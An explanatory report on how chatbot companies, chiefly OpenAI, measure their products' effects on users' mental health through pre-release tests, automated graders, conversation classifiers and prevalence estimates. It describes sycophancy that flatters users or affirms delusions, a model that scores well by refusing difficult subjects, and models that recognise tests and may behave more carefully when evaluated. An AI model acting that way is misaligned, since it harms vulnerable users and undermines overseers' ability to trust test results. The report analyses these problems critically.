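# How fast-growing AI companies govern products whose effects on people they barely know

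## Fast growth and unknown effects

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, in November 2022. People now ask chatbots to draft emails, explain homework and write code. Many also turn to them for comfort, company or advice about their lives, which researchers call *affective use*. The companies can see what their chatbots write, but they know far less about *product effects*, the changes in users' mood, beliefs, habits or relationships that come from using the product. Reading the answers is not enough to identify these effects, because a rude answer may not affect anyone, while a long run of pleasant ones may slowly draw a person away from friends.

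### The companies and their size

Most of the public record concerns OpenAI and five other companies: Google, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, which has built its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX; and Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. Character.AI sells companionship outright, while the others mostly offer general-purpose assistants. But Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state legislature, argued in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that policy should not separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the same underlying technology and design features.

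ChatGPT is the largest of these products. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users at the end of July 2026 and 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, the latter in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In early December it gave about the same total and said more than 100 million of those users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, noted that this figure is monthly and had risen by 350 million in a year. Because it includes people who open the app only once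 a month, it is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly total. Claude has far fewer users, with estimates of 18 to 30 million cited by Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*.

Anthropic is among the most valuable companies in the world. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gave a higher valuation, about $1.5 trillion,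 even though it used the lower offer price of $83. The two figures must rest on different share counts, roughly 13 billion and 18 billion, and Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (2026) pointed out that the company's prospectus yields two valuations. OpenAI is still private. Its latest valuation target, cut from a higher one, was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

### How human approval shapes a chatbot

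Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Then they shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

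The method's weakness is that raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. In *Technological folie à deux*, a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) attribute this to people's preference for information that supports what they already believe and their tendency to reason toward comfortable conclusions. Training on these ratings produces *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Dohnány and colleagues treat it as a case of "proxy failure". The developer wants answers that serve people over the long run but can only collect signals like a thumbs up given within seconds, and a system that maximizes those signals will drift from the developer's goal wherever the two differ. The drift can also go in unexpected directions. The paper cites an experiment in which training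 for more empathetic answers made models more inclined to promote conspiracy theories and to confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

Companies keep training their models after launch and revise them every few weeks, often without changing the product name. A revision can suddenly change how a chatbot talks to people. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively.

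### Three kinds of ignorance

Some product effects are unknown because nobody has tried to measure them. Several US states now require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and Mills Rodrigo observes that such disclosures are untested. A trial of only a few weeks could show whether a reminder changes how long people use a chatbot or how attached they become to it.

Companies may know about other effects that outsiders don't. They have the records of users' conversations, and they can run an *A/B test*, in which they give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what the groups do. They have no general duty to publish the results. JCOTS calls the resulting imbalance "information asymmetry". Companies guard their data and test reports, so governments and independent researchers have to collect their own, slowly and often indirectly. Mills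 Rodrigo blames much of the public's ignorance on the companies' "intentional opacity". Companies do publish some findings, such as OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress. But when information is missing, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company measured an effect and withheld the result or never measured it. Disclosure rules would help only in the first case.

Other effects would be hard to measure even for a well-funded team with full access. These are probably the largest group, for several reasons that compound each other.

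AI products change while researchers are studying them. A study that follows people for six months may start on one version of a model and end several versions later, and the company may have retired all of them by the time a journal publishes the result. Even simple facts go out of date. The paper by Dohnány and colleagues, published in March 2026, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, but OpenAI had announced 900 million the month before.

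Effects may also take months to appear. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, describes a "relational drift" in which people start using a chatbot for work and gradually bring it their private troubles. *Emotional reliance*, an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot, for instance in place of other people, builds up over time, so a single laboratory session is unlikely to detect it. Standard safety tests are also likely to miss it. Dohnány and colleagues criticize them for using short simulated exchanges when some real conversations run for days.

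A harder problem is that lonely and isolated people tend to use chatbots more often and for longer, and people with social anxiety may prefer a partner who cannot reject them. Heavy users could therefore be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*, a difference between groups that comes from who chose to join them rather than from what the product did. Random assignment removes it, at least at the start of a trial, but researchers cannot ethically assign people in crisis to a product that may make them worse. Both explanations can also be true at once. Dohnány and colleagues propose a loop in which isolation leads to more use and more use deepens the isolation, and researchers cannot separate these two effects with data from a single point in time.

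Comparing chatbot users with people who do not use chatbots is also getting harder. JCOTS cites Pew Research Center surveys in which around half of American adults (2026) and 64% of American teenagers (2025) used them. The remaining non-users are a self-selected group. Teenagers who avoid a tool that most of their classmates use probably differ from them in other ways too, and they still live among friends, teachers and parents who use it.

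Rare harms are also hard to detect in small trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a product caused a severe crisis in one user out of 100,000. That would mean 12,000 crises among 1.2 billion people, but a trial with 1,000 participants would have about a 99% chance of recording none. A trial of that size could therefore find a reassuring average effect even if the product severely harmed thousands of people. Conversely, we can infer little about the average effect from a collection of severe cases.

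JCOTS found little evidence of population-wide causal links between design features and harm, which it attributed to the newness of the technology and the complex social and psychological factors involved. It did find growing evidence that chatbot use and emotional harm occur together. Because these factors make causation hard to establish, the lack of causal proof is only weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of harm either.

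### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can easily change a technology early in its life, but cannot yet predict its social consequences. By the time harmful consequences come to light, the technology has often become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought forecasts would keep failing, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors they can detect early and correct easily.

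Chatbots fit his account only partly. A factory or a motorway is hard to alter once it is built, whereas a company can restore an older version of a model in a day. This makes chatbots unusually easy to correct, provided somebody notices the error. But the habits and businesses that form around a model become harder to change over time. Users build routines and attachments, and some may feel a change in the chatbot's manner as a loss. Other businesses build on the product, and investors pay a price that assumes further growth. A company can therefore undo one bad update easily, but would find it much harder to give up a general style of product, such as a warm companion that is always available and remembers everything, after hundreds of millions of people have come to expect it.

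JCOTS draws a parallel with social media, where policy lagged behind the platforms' growth, companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, and a lack of public data delayed intervention. It uses the term "pacing problem" for innovation that outruns both regulation and careful science. It concludes that lawmakers should act on the gravest harms now and use the same laws to compel the release of better information. It concedes that legislators who act now risk adopting untested remedies.

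### Why companies watch engagement

*Engagement metrics*, such as daily active users or the share of users who return, measure how often or how long people use a product. The user totals given earlier are examples. Companies can collect these metrics easily and continuously, and can see within days how a product change affects them. There is no comparable daily measure of whether users are better off.

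The companies have clear financial reasons to watch these counts. About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, and those who stop visiting will not start paying. Investors also read growth as a sign of future revenue, which the companies need. Anthropic, for example, went into its offering with nearly $901 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to Singh. OpenAI aimed to reach 1 billion users by early 2026 but missed that goal as competition slowed its growth, according to US media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

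A company that sells a chatbot for a flat subscription has a much clearer incentive to get people to come back and renew than to prolong their use, since every extra message uses computing power the company pays for and brings in no extra money. Mills Rodrigo's conclusion that companies have a financial incentive to keep people on their platforms for as long as possible is therefore likely too simple for these products. The incentive to win renewals also matters for design. Developers partly choose how far a chatbot behaves like a friend or like a tool, as Dohnány and colleagues stress, and users may well return more readily to one that behaves like a friend.

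Usage counts reveal little about a product's effects on people, because healthy and unhealthy habits would both raise them. OpenAI wrote in a post relayed in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) that six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. The wider range of work suggests that users may have learned what the product is good for, but some may have come to depend on it. If the average covers only people who stayed for six months, part of the rise could also come from less enthusiastic users leaving.

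### Who can produce the evidence

Better evidence has to come from several sources. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test its behavior by sending it prepared messages and judging the replies, though before release only the company and those it invites can do so. Only the companies can analyze real conversations on a large scale; outsiders depend on logs that users choose to share. Both can run experiments, but a university has to recruit volunteers, while a company can randomize a change across its live product without most users noticing. Pollsters and academics can conduct surveys and follow the same people for years without any company's permission. Clinicians, families, journalists and lawyers provide case reports. *External testing*, which means testing by people outside the company, with or without its permission or help, provides a check on what the company reports about itself,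 but its depth depends heavily on the access the testers get. Only the company can link what a chatbot wrote to a particular person with the version that person used and whether they came back the next day, but even the company would have to ask what happened in that person's life in between.

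## Tests of model behavior before release

Companies publish some results of their pre-release safety tests in a *system card*, a document released with the model. OpenAI had long tested for suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests.

### From a policy to a score

The procedure starts with a written policy. OpenAI keeps detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and distinguish good replies from bad ones. Outside clinicians review these guides, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In one of its examples, a user writes that aircraft are hovering over the house and stealing their thoughts. Under the policy, the chatbot should take the fear seriously without agreeing that aircraft are doing this.

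Staff then collect hard conversations. OpenAI takes them from real use and picks the kinds of cases that its existing models handled badly. Most are very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies by older models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The model under test has to write the next reply in each conversation.

A language model called an *automated grader* judges whether each of the tested model's replies meets a policy. OpenAI's main measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing the policy disallows. A reply can pass without helping anyone, so a model could score well by refusing to discuss difficult subjects. OpenAI now also checks how often its models refuse harmless requests.

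Finally, clinicians rate a sample of replies by hand. For the October 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 of them.

### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two test sets, one for emotional reliance and one for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It compared the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default in August 2025 with an update from October 3. The table gives the scores OpenAI announced on October 27, along with its clinicians' ratings and its estimates from real conversations.

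| Area | Automated score, August to October | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Noncompliant replies in real use, compared with August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer | about 80% fewer |

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the grader did. This may be partly because they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than the August version. The way OpenAI built the tests also matters, because old models are bound to score badly on a test assembled from cases they got wrong. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would score higher. All three kinds of evidence point to a real improvement, but the jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates it.

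The clinicians often disagreed. Any two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Two people approving replies at random would agree on 50% of them if each approved half, and on 58% if each approved 70%.

A score of 97% therefore means that the grader rated 97% of the replies as consistent with OpenAI's policy, not that any given clinician would approve of 97% of them. Neither of the two October documents reports how often the grader agreed with clinicians. OpenAI also uses the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so if a guide recommends something unhelpful, the model will learn it and the grader will probably mark it as compliant.

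### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse on the new tests. OpenAI released it in November 2025 and described it as more conversational. It scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. OpenAI called these regressions slight, but the failure rate doubled for mental health and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance.

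OpenAI also measured replies to real users during A/B tests. The results suggested the same decline in performance on emotional reliance but a small improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at greater length, the emotional reliance score fell slightly on the hard cases, but the live measurements showed an improvement with high confidence.

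OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a system card for an update to ChatGPT. Its policy for teenagers is stricter than the one for adults. For example, the model must not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In hard test cases about eating disorders, 80.8% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, followed the policy, up from 63.5% for the previous default model. On emotional reliance, it scored 92.1%, slightly below its predecessor's 93.7%.

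OpenAI described some of the under-18 results as gains but also wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences. On the eating disorder test, the difference between 63.5% and 80.8% would be significant in a simple comparison with more than about 50 conversations per model. Either that test is very small or OpenAI worded its statement loosely.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The largest gains were again in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Most of the card deals with other dangers, such as cyberattacks and models that evade human control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the launch. The last covers under-18s and high-risk conversations, but none mentions mental health by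 name. The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on November 17 and discusses biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities near the start.

The tests have also begun to cover more ordinary troubles. In September OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledged that most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies. Such evaluations may miss someone who asks a chatbot every evening how to handle a difficult marriage, even if the advice gradually changes the marriage. OpenAI listed the benchmark among the tests in two October releases, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

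### Long conversations

THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had admitted its safeguards worked well in short exchanges but could become less reliable in long ones. In October 2025, OpenAI built a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

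Other long-conversation tests were harder. In May 2026 OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually, and reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave no starting rate. If the gain is relative to the old rate, the old rate was at most about 67%, since a rate can't exceed 100%, and the model failed at least a third of these cases before the update.

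The same update addressed risks that become clear only across separate conversations. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use when a later request seems harmless by itself. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors about the person. That month, Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* reported that Mpathic, a Seattle company, had found similar weaknesses in the leading chatbots, which mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation.

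A fixed transcript can test only one reply at a time, so OpenAI also uses simulated users, who react to what the chatbot writes, and grades every reply in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in this test than the model it replaced. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so failures tripled. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad replies during online experiments and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The online result is only modestly reassuring, since OpenAI had warned with GPT-5.1 that A/B tests give imprecise estimates of such rare failures. GPT-6 Astra later improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated tests, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

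These scores are per reply, not per conversation. If each reply had a 9.9% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share lower.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a chatbot answers n test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

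OpenAI's October 2025 test sets each had a little over 1,000 conversations. A perfect score on 1,000 conversations would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, ChatGPT would still fail 120,000 times a week if each of its 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week.

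Simulated users make it practical to run 30,000 conversations, but clinicians can't read them all, so the result depends on how accurate the automated grader is. A grader that missed one failure in five would raise the required number of conversations to 37,500. In 30,000 conversations, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 good replies would produce about 30 false alarms that someone would have to check.

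The calculation also assumes that the company draws its tests at random from the conversations it wants to know about. Tests made of hard cases can set a bound only for hard cases. OpenAI warns in its cards that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed about one in four of the hard harassment cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used representative prompts and estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one failure in 2,100. The models differ, but most of the gap in failure rates must come from the choice of prompts.

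Tests that use representative prompts can miss serious failures that affect few users. OpenAI estimates that only a small fraction of users show signs of a crisis in a given week, so a chatbot could respond badly to nearly all of them and still score above 99% on a random sample of everyday conversations.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful when models pass nearly all of it. OpenAI introduced its hard cases because its models had come close to the maximum score on earlier tests, but the new tests may not stay useful for long either. The October 2025 model already scored 97.6% on the emotional reliance set in the document that introduced the set.

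Replacing or revising a test makes it hard to follow progress over time. OpenAI scored the August 2025 model at 50.7% on emotional reliance in October and at 68.8% in November. It had warned that the tests might change, and it now advises readers not to compare scores from different system cards. Readers can therefore compare the published scores within a table, but cannot use them to plot a trend from 2025 to the end of 2026.

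Models may also recognize that they are in a test. OpenAI reported signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 8.83% of cases during simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. If models also recognize simulated crises and behave more carefully when they do, their scores will be too high.

### Tests for sycophancy

To test for sycophancy, a tester can ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot changes its reply. The tester can also submit a weak essay as the user's own work and then as a stranger's, and compare the praise. OpenAI had no launch test of this kind when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, listed "minimizing sycophancy" among OpenAI's advances.

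The October 2025 addendum, the GPT-5.1 addendum and the August 2026 card report no separate score for sycophancy. The mental health test covers its most dangerous form, in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion. But calling a poor business plan brilliant breaks no content policy, and the reply would count as "not_unsafe" even if the user then put their savings into the plan.

### Comparing companies

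Anthropic and Google also publish safety documents with their models, but scores from different companies are hard to compare. If each company writes its own policy, picks its own hard cases and uses its own grader, one company's lower score may only mean that its test was harder. A fair comparison would test every model on the same conversations.

In August 2026, Transluce, a research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing or roleplay about suicide. The test was very large but averaged only about 650 conversations per variant. By the 3/n rule, a variant with no failures in 650 conversations could still fail up to about 0.5% of the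 time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could study how the interfaces most testers use differ from the apps most people use. OpenAI itself runs most of its content tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so the complete product may do better than the published scores indicate.

### Replies and readers

The main limit of all these tests is that they grade text without measuring how it affects the reader. Another OpenAI example shows how ChatGPT should answer a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The sample reply is warm, explains that the chatbot can't replace other people, and asks what makes talking to AI feel easier. It would pass the test whether the user thought about the question and called a friend, or felt better understood than they had in months and came back the next evening.

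To infer a product's effects from its test scores, a company would need to know how people's lives change after good and bad replies, and how much one reply matters among hundreds. Clinicians can make an informed guess, but most of what they know comes from treating patients face to face. Simulated users can't answer these questions either, because their reactions are only a model's prediction of how a lonely or frightened person would behave.

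## What companies learn from their users' conversations

Chatbot companies can study real users as well as simulated ones because they hold an enormous record of what people write to their products. They can count how often people seek comfort, show signs of a crisis or treat the chatbot as a friend. Unlike any pre-release test, these counts cover actual users, but they leave out the parts of users' lives that don't come up in conversation with the chatbot.

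### Labels instead of readers

No staff could read the conversations of a billion people, so companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The classifier is often itself a language model. Given a conversation and a written question, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie", it labels the conversation yes, no or unsure. The company needs to keep only these labels, which it adds up across millions of conversations. If it ties them to account numbers, it can also follow one person's use over several weeks or compare the labels with that person's survey replies.

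In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's data to make roughly 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary of the same work, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, reports nearly 40 million "interactions", probably meaning classifications rather than conversations.

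The researchers wrote 25 questions in two tiers. Five broad ones are about whether a conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 cover specific signs, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. A specific question runs only if a related broad one comes back positive. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion, but any sign the broad questions miss counts as absent.

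### OpenAI's study of voice users

The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI expected speech to encourage affective use more than text does. It compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning everyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

Even among heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of conversations that triggered each classifier for each of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. On most classifiers, the typical user's share was close to zero, often below 1%. Conversations in the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and for a few people, more than half of all conversations did. A platform-wide average would hide these people almost completely.

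OpenAI also showed both groups an 11-question survey in mid-November 2024 and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in each group did.

The survey was also a check on the classifiers. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more often expressed affection or sought support. So the labels seem to track something users would recognize in themselves. But the comparison covers only about 400 people, all of whom chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. The survey missed anyone who never used the website, which could include some voice mode users, since voice mode was at first available only on phones.

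The researchers then followed heavy users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of emotional signs. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, while a small group's sloped upward. The flat and downward lines are only limited evidence against the "relational drift" that Wei described, even for the typical heavy user. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some decline afterward was likely in any case, and some may have drifted before the study began. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives caused the increases.

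Conversation logs are easy to misread. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. This is more likely because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud than because talking aloud makes people more emotional. In a trial that ran alongside the platform study, researchers assigned people to voice or text and found no clear evidence that voice had that effect.

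### The October 2025 estimates

The platform study covered emotion in general. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for more serious conditions, stated as *prevalence*, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the weekly rates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time. The last column of the table applies the same rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users of late 2026.

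| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs in the same week, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The two suicide figures use different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit indications of planning or intent, but it counted messages with implicit signs as well. The share of users who gave either kind of sign is therefore at least 0.15% and probably higher, but OpenAI did not publish it.

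A weekly rate is hard to compare with health statistics, which usually cover a year. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week. Platformer quotes a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI gave no yearly figure and no breakdown by age or country, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ChatGPT's users are in more or less distress than other people.

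The last column of the table is a projection that assumes the rates have not changed. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. Platformer hoped for new figures within six months or a year, which might have shown whether OpenAI's changes to the model were helping, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the 0.15% rate to a user base that had reached 900 million, and estimated that 1.35 million people a week expressed suicidal plans or intent.

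More recent figures from OpenAI mostly concern how teenagers spend their time. In October 2026 the company said that they use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These engagement metrics don't measure distress. The average could also obscure problems if teenagers resemble the adult voice users, a small minority of whom had most of the emotional conversations. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is reassuring, but the figure would include a teenager who asks one homework question and then talks about loneliness all evening.

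### When most alarms are false

Rare conditions are difficult to count even with a very good classifier. Consider an illustrative case. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users:

- 700 show the signs, and the classifier flags 560 of them.
- 999,300 do not, and the classifier flags about 999 of them.

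The classifier flags 1,559 people, but only about 36% are true cases. The measured rate is about 0.16%, more than double the true rate, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of healthy users.

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. If *s* is the share of true cases that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

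true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.07% again. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate *f*, though. If the measured rate were 0.07%, with *s* at 80% and *f* at 0.05%, the true rate would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 of 800 million users. With *s* at 50% and no false positives, it would be 0.14%, or more than a million users. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to measure a false-positive rate of a few in ten thousand, which requires experts to check a great many ordinary conversations.

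OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote. It compared its task to testing for a rare disease and said it had to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. It did not publish its false-positive or false-negative rates, or say whether it had corrected its estimates for these errors. The October figures are best read as orders of magnitude. It is plausible that hundreds of thousands of people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but the 560,000 figure could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

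False positives can also hide trends. If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.14%, the measured rate would rise by only 36%, because the number of false positives would stay about the same.

False flags also fall more often on heavy users. Suppose a classifier checks every message and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Heavy users would then look more troubled than light users even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues recognized a similar bias toward false positives in long conversations and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. Their survey also gives some support to the finding that heavy users are more emotional, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain it.

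### Anthropic's studies of Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that people used Claude directly for emotional or psychological needs in 2.9% of conversations, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, given to a US House subcommittee, cites the 2.9% figure. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations and used Clio, a tool in which Claude summarizes conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar summaries. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive over a conversation, but Anthropic cautioned that this could not show a lasting benefit.

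Anthropic's 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used Claude to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations for the risk that users would come away with a distorted picture of reality, adopt value judgments that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe risk appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder risk was far more common, at around one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were highest in personal areas such as relationships. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more favorably than others, so training on users' ratings could make such conversations more common. The study measured the potential for harm, and in most cases it could not show whether users' beliefs or actions changed.

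Wei also cites an OpenAI usage study in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were roleplay. The Claude figure counts conversations rather than messages, so the comparison doesn't show that people turn to Claude for emotional support more than to ChatGPT.

The choice of unit also explains much of the gap between these small percentages and the surveys Wei mentions, in which 25 to 50% of people said they used language models for mental health purposes. If someone has 50 conversations a month and one is about a panic attack, only 2% of their conversations concern mental health, but they still count as a person who uses chatbots for that purpose, so both figures can be correct. For a company estimating how many people a change in the chatbot's manner might affect, the share of users is usually more relevant.

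### The people who do read chats

OpenAI designed the platform study so that no person would read the conversations, and the automated process kept only the labels. This protects users but makes errors harder to find, because researchers cannot read the conversations behind a surprising result. Phang and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method.

People do read users' chats for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies, and internal documents showed them training it to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. Some of the work to reduce the risks in this report therefore depends on strangers reading private conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries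 to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew that people were reading their chats. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Meta also uses contractors. It told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information they see, though they may see some of it when working on projects to personalize its AI.

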